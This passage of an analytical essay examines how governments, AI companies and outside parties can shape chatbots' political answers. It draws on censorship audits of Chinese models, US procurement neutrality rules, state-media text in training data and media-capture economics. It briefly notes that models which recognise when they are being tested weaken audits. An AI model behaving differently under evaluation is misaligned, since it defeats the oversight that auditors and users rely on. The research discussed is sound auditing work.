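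It is also unclear whether anyone at xAI chose those sources. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers noticed extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests, so deliberate steering is possible. But Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, traced what five models read about the Senate races and found that Grok often read *The New York Times*. Convovo's result is also weak evidence of what most voters saw, because Convovo used the interface for software developers. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question.

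### Governments

China openly requires AI companies to restrict political content. This is formal censorship, which falls outside the definition of media capture, but the Chinese case provides the best measurements of what a determined government can do. Rules in force since August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before release. According to Ball and Hackemann, the regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

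Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's were completely wrong, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

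To test whether the Chinese models refused questions simply because they were trained on censored text, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English, where Chinese training text should matter less. Refusals fell, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also narrowed on topics that Chinese media discuss openly, which makes weak technology an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model tested that predates the 2023 rules. Pan and Xu do not claim causation, but regulation fits these results better than training data does.

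The US government applies this pressure through purchasing. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", stops agencies from buying models that incorporate concepts such as critical race theory or unconscious bias. Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja see the order as an attempt to force the government's ideology on AI companies (*Information Access of the Oppressed*, 2026). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, drafted contract terms containing "unbiased AI principles". Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of the draft (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The agency accepted some of the comments and issued the terms on 1 October 2026, and they took effect on 19 October (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). The same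 month, the Pentagon sent its own buyers guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

On 1 December Vice President JD Vance accused the makers of nearly every major model of building secular and progressive views into their answers, according to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). There is some evidence that models lean left. Aldahoul and colleagues note that earlier research usually places them between moderate and slightly left of centre, and GPT's choices in the Convovo test leaned much further left. None of this establishes that the companies intended the lean.

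A neutrality rule could therefore correct a real bias, but it could also reward companies for pleasing whoever decides what counts as neutral. The order covers only what agencies buy, and it is not known whether any company has changed its public chatbot to keep federal business. Faddoul notes that after Trump's second inauguration Apple revised its training instructions so that its AI would not label Trump's supporters "radical" or "extreme". The timing is consistent with Apple anticipating what the government wanted, but doesn't prove that it did.

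### Outside parties

A government can also influence a model without any power over the company that makes it, because models learn from text on the open web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this influence in six linked studies, five of them about China.

Researchers examined a public collection of web text of the kind that companies use to train AI systems. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. This was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the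 material in place.

Commercial models had evidently been trained on state-media text. Given the first ten words of a distinctive state-media phrase, they could supply the next ten for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of phrases. To test the effect of such training, Waight and colleagues gave a small open model, Llama 2, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of cases. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics had a weaker effect, so exposure to Chinese text in general does not fully explain the result.

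Commercial models behaved the same way. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and picked the Chinese version as more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. For questions on other subjects, they picked it about half the time. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This last result is only a correlation. The models in the paper are old, but Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies on newer ones and got similar results.

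Researchers believe that the Chinese government's influence on AI systems' answers has so far been unintended. The government wrote the articles to persuade its citizens, and AI companies collected them along with other text. Researchers can use *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state-media articles, to look for the same effect from many more governments. Now that the effect is publicly known, a government could try to produce it deliberately.

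Outsiders can steer answers more quickly through web search. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checked 168 answers about the midterms from seven chatbots and found that 48.2 per cent cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news. One answer mentioned the site's politics, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). The sites' backers did not need an AI company's cooperation to be cited, though a citation does not necessarily slant an answer. NewsGuard also has an interest in the problem because it sells reliability labels.

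### The Besley–Prat terms applied to AI

In Besley and Prat's model, the government buys the media's silence when nτa is less than r, the value of re-election. Each term needs some adjustment before this condition can be applied to AI providers.

The number of outlets, n, is small if it counts only the companies behind the most popular chatbots, but newspapers and broadcasters are outlets too. In the basic model, one honest newspaper informs everybody, so a government that silenced every chatbot would gain nothing while that newspaper survived. Capturing AI helps a government only if enough voters get political news solely from a chatbot, which is closer to Trombetta and Rossignoli's version of the model.

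Audience revenue, a, is probably low for an AI provider. A newspaper sells copies with a scoop, but a chatbot mostly relays what reporters have found, and few people would subscribe because it answered one question about a minister honestly. However, a provider could lose a lot of business if customers discovered that it had sold its answers. Besley and Prat's model has no term for this loss, but one can easily be added. If p is the chance of exposure and L the business lost, a provider will want at least a + pL to cooperate, which costs the government τ(a + pL).

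Suppose, using invented numbers, that a = 1, L = 50, τ = 2 and r = 100. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, buying each provider costs 12, and the government can afford eight. If auditing raises the chance to one in two, the price rises to 52 and the government can afford only one. Audits could in this way protect even people who never read them.

The transaction cost, τ, is probably low as well, because AI companies want contracts, licences and permits that governments routinely and lawfully grant. American purchasing rules are at least public and apply to all bidders, so they are easier to challenge than a private bribe. In China the government hardly needs to offer companies anything, since a company that refuses to comply cannot release its product.

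Bribing an AI provider is more valuable to a government than bribing a newspaper. Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief, paid the tabloid *El Tío* by the headline, but a provider that edits its system prompt changes every later answer on the subject, for every user. Anyone can also find evidence of the deal by asking the system about that subject.

Two of the model's assumptions fit chatbots less well. One is that outlets cannot invent news. A chatbot can tell voters something false, as the answer about Liu Xiaobo did, either by design or because the language model could not produce a better answer, and this can leave voters worse off than if they had received no answer.

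Each chatbot answer goes to a single person, so one honest answer does not inform everyone. Answers also vary with the person. Researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users ask election questions through their own accounts just before the midterms, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and off. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by a tiny amount, 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These preliminary results show answers tilting slightly towards users' views rather than serving an owner's interests. But a provider could use the same kind of personalization to mislead only undecided voters in one state, and honest answers to other people would not correct what those voters were told.

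### How far competition and auditing protect users

Of the replies to these worries, auditing has the most evidence behind it. Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, which they could not do with a newspaper editor, and repeated questioning uncovered the partiality of four companies, the refusals of Chinese models and the traces of state media. The main weakness is that most audits use the developer interface rather than people's own accounts. The Princeton team avoided this with a browser extension that worked inside the accounts of 160 volunteers, though that is a small sample. Models that recognise when they are being tested are a harder problem to solve.

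Users can also switch to a system that answers differently, since Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than 10 per cent of the races Convovo tested. But people leave a source over bias only if they notice it. Crude interference with Grok became public, and xAI had to explain it. Detecting a partiality of 0.04 or 0.15 takes thousands of answers, so the fear of losing customers probably restrains blatant steering but does little to prevent subtle steering. None of these studies measured whether users left Grok after its scandals.

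Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help in a more limited way. Running one yourself removes the provider's system prompt and filters, but not the effects of training. DeepSeek publishes its models and was still the second most partial company. Retraining can change a model's politics, as the Llama 2 experiment did with a few thousand articles, but both propagandists and their critics can do it. Government purchasing could also reduce this source of variety, since the industry complained that the draft federal terms might exclude open-source AI.

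Newspapers and broadcasters are the strongest protection for now. Few people rely mainly on chatbots for news, and journalists publicized several of these incidents. How long this lasts depends partly on how much publishers come to rely on AI companies for readers and income.

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that chatbots will improve public debate. In the essay that Roper discusses in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Williams says that social media moved influence from experts to popular opinion, and that language models move it back. He argues that AI companies make money by selling something close to expert advice, and that partisan or false answers damage the product and invite lawsuits. Roper objects that this shift replaces media owners with AI owners who have even less interest in challenging the powerful, and that models absorb prejudices from their training data.

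Williams compares chatbots with social media, so examples of chatbot errors alone do not refute him. CITP Blog mentions a *Washington Post* test in which chatbots invented electoral races and misidentified candidates, but knowing which is worse would require putting the same questions to a social media feed. He may well be right about the average answer, but a system that is usually more accurate can still be easier to control if a handful of companies control its settings. Strong enough government pressure also overrides the commercial incentive he relies on. DeepSeek competes worldwide on the quality of its answers, yet it refused more than a third of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese.

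## How corporate and political power reinforce each other through information

A government can buy media owners' silence only if it can give them something they want. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that large companies want so much from governments, and often get it, because market power gives them both a stronger reason to influence politics and the means to do so.

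### The Medici vicious circle

Zingales argues that laws and contracts never cover every situation, and that where they leave open who gets a profit, companies press legislators, regulators and courts for a larger share. He is objecting to the textbook account of a competitive market, in which a company takes the law as given and has no power over anyone because its customers, workers and suppliers can all go elsewhere.

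This favours concentrated industries. Suppose a change in the law is worth 100 to an industry and lobbying for it costs 10. If the industry has 50 equal firms, each gains 2, so none will pay for the campaign alone. If it has two equal firms, each gains 50, so either will be willing to pay the full 10.

Large firms can also make promises that small ones cannot. Where bribery is illegal and fairly rare, a company may instead let an official hope for a well-paid job later, which works only if the official expects the company to survive. Zingales notes that at the height of the financial crisis, an offer from Citigroup was hard to believe, while one from JPMorgan Chase still seemed reliable.

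The same market power makes a company a target for the government. A government can take part of a monopolist's profit without reducing output, and can say that it is correcting a market distortion, according to a summary of Zingales's argument in ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog he helps edit. The company therefore tries to influence the government before it acts against the company. Money buys political power, which helps the company make more money. Zingales calls this the Medici vicious circle, after the banking family that ruled Florence. One of his examples is the East India Company, founded in 1600 with a monopoly meant to last 15 years. It kept some of its privileges until 1833 through bribes, lobbying and a £3.2 million loan to the British Treasury.

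Modern companies spend surprisingly little on lobbying. Google, for example, spent $16 million in 2014, one fiftieth of 1 per cent of its revenue. Zingales argues that a powerful company rarely needs to pay, much as a feared Mafia boss rarely needs violence, so researchers should look at what companies obtain. His argument is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute because both high and low spending would fit it.

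The outcomes Zingales lists are suggestive at best. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission concluded that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, but the commissioners unanimously dropped the case. Google employees and associates visited the White House 427 times between early 2009 and October 2015, but nothing shows that the visits influenced the decision. Zingales also cites Thomas Lambert's finding that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied. This evidence is more systematic, though banks that lobby may differ from others in ways that also matter to regulators.

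### Newspapers and the companies that finance them

Voters can punish a politician for doing a company a favour only if they hear about it. Zingales therefore treats the media as one of the factors that can slow or speed up the circle, along with the courts, campaign finance rules and the prevailing ideology. Companies influence coverage through advertising, ownership, financing and control of information that reporters need. He thinks freedom from corporate pressure matters as much as freedom from government censorship.

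A profitable press can work against corporate influence. An ordinary voter gains almost nothing by studying a regulation that is worth millions to the companies it covers, so most voters stay ignorant while the companies lobby. In *Media versus Special Interests*, Dyck, Moss and Zingales (2013) argue that news outlets partly solve this problem by mixing coverage of such regulations with entertainment. They found that the American "muckraking" magazines of the early twentieth century, which exposed business and political abuses, affected how members of Congress voted on regulation.

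That protection weakens when a newspaper depends on the companies it covers. Zingales examined bank lending in *Are Newspapers Captured by Banks*, a 2016 ProMarket article. Many Italian newspapers were losing money or deep in debt, and two recent government measures had divided them. In January 2015 the government forced large cooperative banks to become ordinary stock companies, a change their managers fiercely opposed. The major banks supported the second measure, a fund called Atlante that the government sponsored in April 2016 to buy banks' bad loans and new shares.

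A research assistant classified articles from the first nine days after each announcement as favourable, neutral or critical. The Italian newspapers were mildly against the first measure and strongly for the second, while leading foreign newspapers leaned in favour of the first and against the second. More indebted Italian newspapers sided more with the banks on both measures. The government backed both measures, so a wish to please ministers cannot explain the pattern. Two regular commentators for *Il Corriere della Sera*, one of the more indebted papers, criticised Atlante in other publications but wrote nothing about it in the *Corriere*.

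Zingales admits that two events are too few for a firm conclusion. He also assumes that the foreign newspapers were unbiased, but they may have shared the outlook of foreign investors.

In *Media Capture by Banks*, Durante, Fabiani and colleagues (2025) matched 20 newspapers in France, Germany, Spain and Britain to their main banks and collected 5,184 articles about banks' quarterly results from 2013 to 2018. Newspapers favoured their own lenders: compared with other banks, a lender's profits were 19 percentage points more likely than its losses to get coverage. This is hard to explain by readers' tastes, because even readers who like banks in general are unlikely to care about one particular bank only in the quarters when it makes money.

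The bias was stronger at heavily indebted newspapers and, in coverage of quarterly results, when the bank was short of capital. It also extended to policy coverage during the eurozone debt crisis, when newspapers whose banks held more of the troubled countries' bonds were less likely to blame banks for the crisis or to support debt relief at lenders' expense. This finding is less conclusive because those newspapers' readers may have held the same views.

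### When the government controls the company

Zingales wants a balance of power between the state and firms. A state that is too weak cannot enforce property rights, and one that is too strong will seize companies' profits. Companies that are too strong write the rules for themselves. He thinks the Scandinavian countries today and the United States in the later twentieth century have come closest to this balance, thanks to impartial administration and competitive markets.

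An article from the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, argues that Zingales overlooks another danger: a strong government can use a private company for political ends without nationalising it. This requires no conspiracy, because regulators have wide discretion, some favour one party, and companies learn to show loyalty through donations, advertising and public statements. The article offers little evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism fits some cases, such as Hungary's use of state advertising, better than Zingales's main account does.

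Zingales's survey of political systems includes patronage regimes, such as Indonesia under Suharto, in which rulers hand out licences and monopolies. He observes that countries move back and forth between these regimes and systems run by rich businessmen. But when he discusses an overly strong state, he worries mainly that it will take companies' money. A government that wants favourable coverage may prefer to keep a media owner rich and dependent on it.

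The remedy depends partly on whether the company or the government controls the other. Breaking up a dominant company reduces its power over the government, but being able to threaten a break-up gives the government power over the company. Rules that limit officials' discretion help in both cases.

### Publishers' dependence on platforms and AI companies

Platforms and AI companies bring readers to publishers, pay some publishers for articles and compete with all of them for attention. Sevignani, Theine and Tröger (2025), in *Toward Media Environment Capture*, propose the term "media environment capture" for this kind of dependence. A technology company can buy or fund a news organisation, supply the tools it needs at every stage from reporting to distribution, or change the laws and public debate that journalists work within. By their definition, capture occurs when journalism could no longer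 function without the company's contribution.

The concept covers pressures that a list of newspaper owners would not reveal, but it stretches the meaning of "capture". A newspaper may depend on Google for readers and still investigate Google. Dependence makes control possible, but to show control, researchers must find a change in coverage like the one Durante and colleagues measured. They could adapt that study's method by comparing how newspapers with and without OpenAI contracts report good and bad news about OpenAI.

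There is good evidence of the dependence itself. *Who Owns the Answer* (Dragomir, 2026) cites a Pew study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults, in which AI summaries appeared 18 per cent of the time. When a summary appeared, people clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits and a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent. Without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15 per cent. Google may show summaries mostly for questions with short answers, which could explain some of the gap. Media executives, who have reason to worry about losing search traffic, forecast in a Reuters Institute survey that it would fall by more than 40 per cent in three years.

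Licensing has not made up for the losses. According to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), AI companies make confidential deals mainly with well-known publishers, especially those able to sue. Local newspapers and publishers in languages other than English are largely left out. At first, publishers with deals received many more clicks from AI systems than those without, but by the end of 2025 this advantage had almost disappeared as click-through rates fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

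According to Brookings, publishers lose traffic to AI products and then seek replacement income in markets that companies such as Google and Microsoft increasingly control. Publishers also cannot opt out of Google's AI products without harming their visibility in search.

Sites that opt out can also make chatbots' answers worse. Suppose a chatbot can read ten sites on a subject, eight independent and two partisan. If four of the independent sites block it, the partisan share rises from a fifth to a third. A campaign group or government that wants to spread its message has no reason to block chatbots. Brookings cites a European Parliament study that warns that selective licensing can similarly leave AI companies with biased and incomplete data. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

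### From a few AI companies to weaker resistance

The Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms' *Final Report* (2019) applied Zingales's argument to Google and Facebook. He helped to organise the committee, a group of more than 30 academics and policy experts. The report attributes the companies' political strength to their wealth, their control over news distribution, technical complexity that confuses regulators, their ability to mobilise users, and their claim to be national champions. It also notes that three people held voting control of the two companies.

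Dragomir extends the argument to AI, contending that choices about training data, interfaces and the rules that shape a model's behaviour are "editorial in effect", even if nobody involved thinks of themselves as an editor. He also notes that power can come from contracts as well as shares. Under an agreement revised in April 2026, for example, Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner and has a licence to its technology until 2032.

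Together, these arguments describe a Medici circle. A few companies supply most AI answers, control much of what citizens learn, and depend on government favours. Citizens therefore become less able to resist either the companies or the government, which makes it easier for the government to protect the companies from competition.

| Link in the chain | What has been observed | What is still conjecture |
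|---|---|---|
| Few providers | A handful of companies run the most popular chatbots | That the market will shrink to one or two |
| Dependence on the state | US agencies set neutrality terms for the AI they buy; China requires approval before release | That a democratic government has traded favours for slanted public answers |
| Control of what citizens learn | Providers can change answers, and some models favour their makers | That people will rely on chatbots enough for this to decide elections |
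| Weaker resistance | The closure of local newspapers tends to reduce voters' knowledge and turnout | That AI systems will have a similar or larger effect |

The chain holds only if every link does, and the later links are the weakest. Few people get most of their news from chatbots, and Hungarian voters removed a government whose allies controlled most of the media market. Zingales himself observes that Donald Trump won in 2016 without the endorsement of any of the 100 largest American corporations. Companies can be very good at obtaining a tax break or a longer copyright but poor at getting their preferred president elected. A slanted chatbot might therefore have more effect on an obscure regulation, about which few people have an opinion or another source of information, than on a presidential vote.

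Another reply is that publishers have leverage too. Brookings argues that AI companies need a steady supply of reliable reporting and will harm their own products if they ruin the people who provide it. But a single AI company gains little by paying for journalism that its competitors can also use, and it can rely for some time on already published work. Publishers would have more leverage if they bargained together.

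Dominance may also be temporary. Zingales accepts that temporary market power encourages innovation. His example is the video rental chain Blockbuster, whose network of shops kept competitors out until people could rent films over the internet. He worries about companies that use politics to prevent the next such change. For AI, the warning signs would be rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow or contracts that only they can win.

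### Plurality reviews and the Fox–Sky case

The Stigler Committee proposes two reviews for every merger between news providers. The usual competition review would cover prices and quality. A separate plurality review would test whether the merged company would hold too much of voters' attention, measured by the attention share that Prat uses in his power index. Prat served on the subcommittee that wrote this proposal.

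Britain tried something close to this when Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox sought to buy the broadcaster Sky. The European Commission found no competition problem in April 2017. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) then considered media plurality, using a survey of 2,894 people. Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute puts Sky's share of the country's news attention at about 6 per cent and that of Murdoch's News Corp at about 3. Their combined share would have been roughly 10 per cent after rounding, behind only the BBC and ITN.

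If every voter is naive, an attention share of 10 per cent gives a power index of 0.11 in Prat's formula, enough to turn a 55.5–44.5 defeat into a tie. If only 8.5 per cent of voters are naive, the index falls below 0.01. The case for intervention therefore depends on how cautious a regulator wants to be about the worst case.

The CMA's *21st Century Fox / Sky merger inquiry* reports that in June 2018 the culture secretary agreed that Fox's proposed purchase of Sky was against the public interest and that selling Sky News would be the best remedy. The Stigler Committee describes the merger as blocked, but Advanced Television's *Culture Secretary clears 21C Fox Sky bid* reports that the government later accepted undertakings to sell Sky News and allowed the bid to go ahead. Fox lost Sky because Comcast outbid it in an auction that September, offering £30.6 billion, according to DW's *Comcast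 outbids Fox in battle for UK broadcaster Sky* (2018). The review showed that a regulator can measure attention across platforms and use the result to set conditions.

Merger reviews would miss most of what worries people about AI, because an AI provider can gain a large audience without buying a news organisation, and licensing and cloud contracts are not mergers. Regulators would need to review attention shares regularly, even when no one proposes a merger.

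### Rules for owners and for AI answers

Prat also recommends conflict-of-interest rules, because an owner who makes far more from cars than from newspapers may trade friendly coverage for a tariff on imported cars. Governments could restrict such ownership or require safeguards for editors. For AI, a ban on owners with other interests would exclude much of the industry, since companies such as Google and Microsoft have large businesses outside news. A more realistic rule would require companies to separate the staff who seek government contracts from those who decide how a model handles politics, and to record any contact between them.

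Disclosure is easier to apply. The Stigler Committee wants platforms to reveal when they deliberately demote a subject and what help they give to politicians. The equivalent for AI would be to publish system prompts, log changes to them and show the sources behind each answer. Outsiders would still have to audit the models for slant learned in training, and would need a way to check that the published prompt is the one in use.

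European media regulators have begun to consider how plurality law might cover AI. Dragomir's study grew out of work for several of them, and he proposes adding AI systems to the national surveys that already track media ownership and funding. Regulators could start with what they can observe, such as which sources an assistant cites and which publishers have licences, and then seek legal powers to get information on training data and confidential contracts. His plan would give them better information, but they would still have to decide how much concentration is too much.

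The greatest risk comes from rules about content, such as neutrality requirements, because they can give a government a new means of capture. Even in the Fox–Sky case, a minister made the final decision, although the government described his role as quasi-judicial. The Stigler Committee warns that industry could gain control of the new digital regulator it recommends, and suggests first housing the regulator in an established agency with a broad remit. Limits on attention shares are safer than judgements about bias because outsiders can verify the calculations.

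Money for journalism carries a similar risk. Brookings favours licensing at rates set by law, with guaranteed inclusion for local and independent media. But an official who chooses which outlets qualify would have much the same power as one who hands out state advertising. The Stigler Committee's news subcommittee suggests giving each citizen a voucher, perhaps $50 a year, to spend on news outlets of their choice. Some of the money would go to partisan or trivial outlets, but the vouchers would also support reporters whose work AI systems rely on, without letting ministers or AI companies choose whom to pay.
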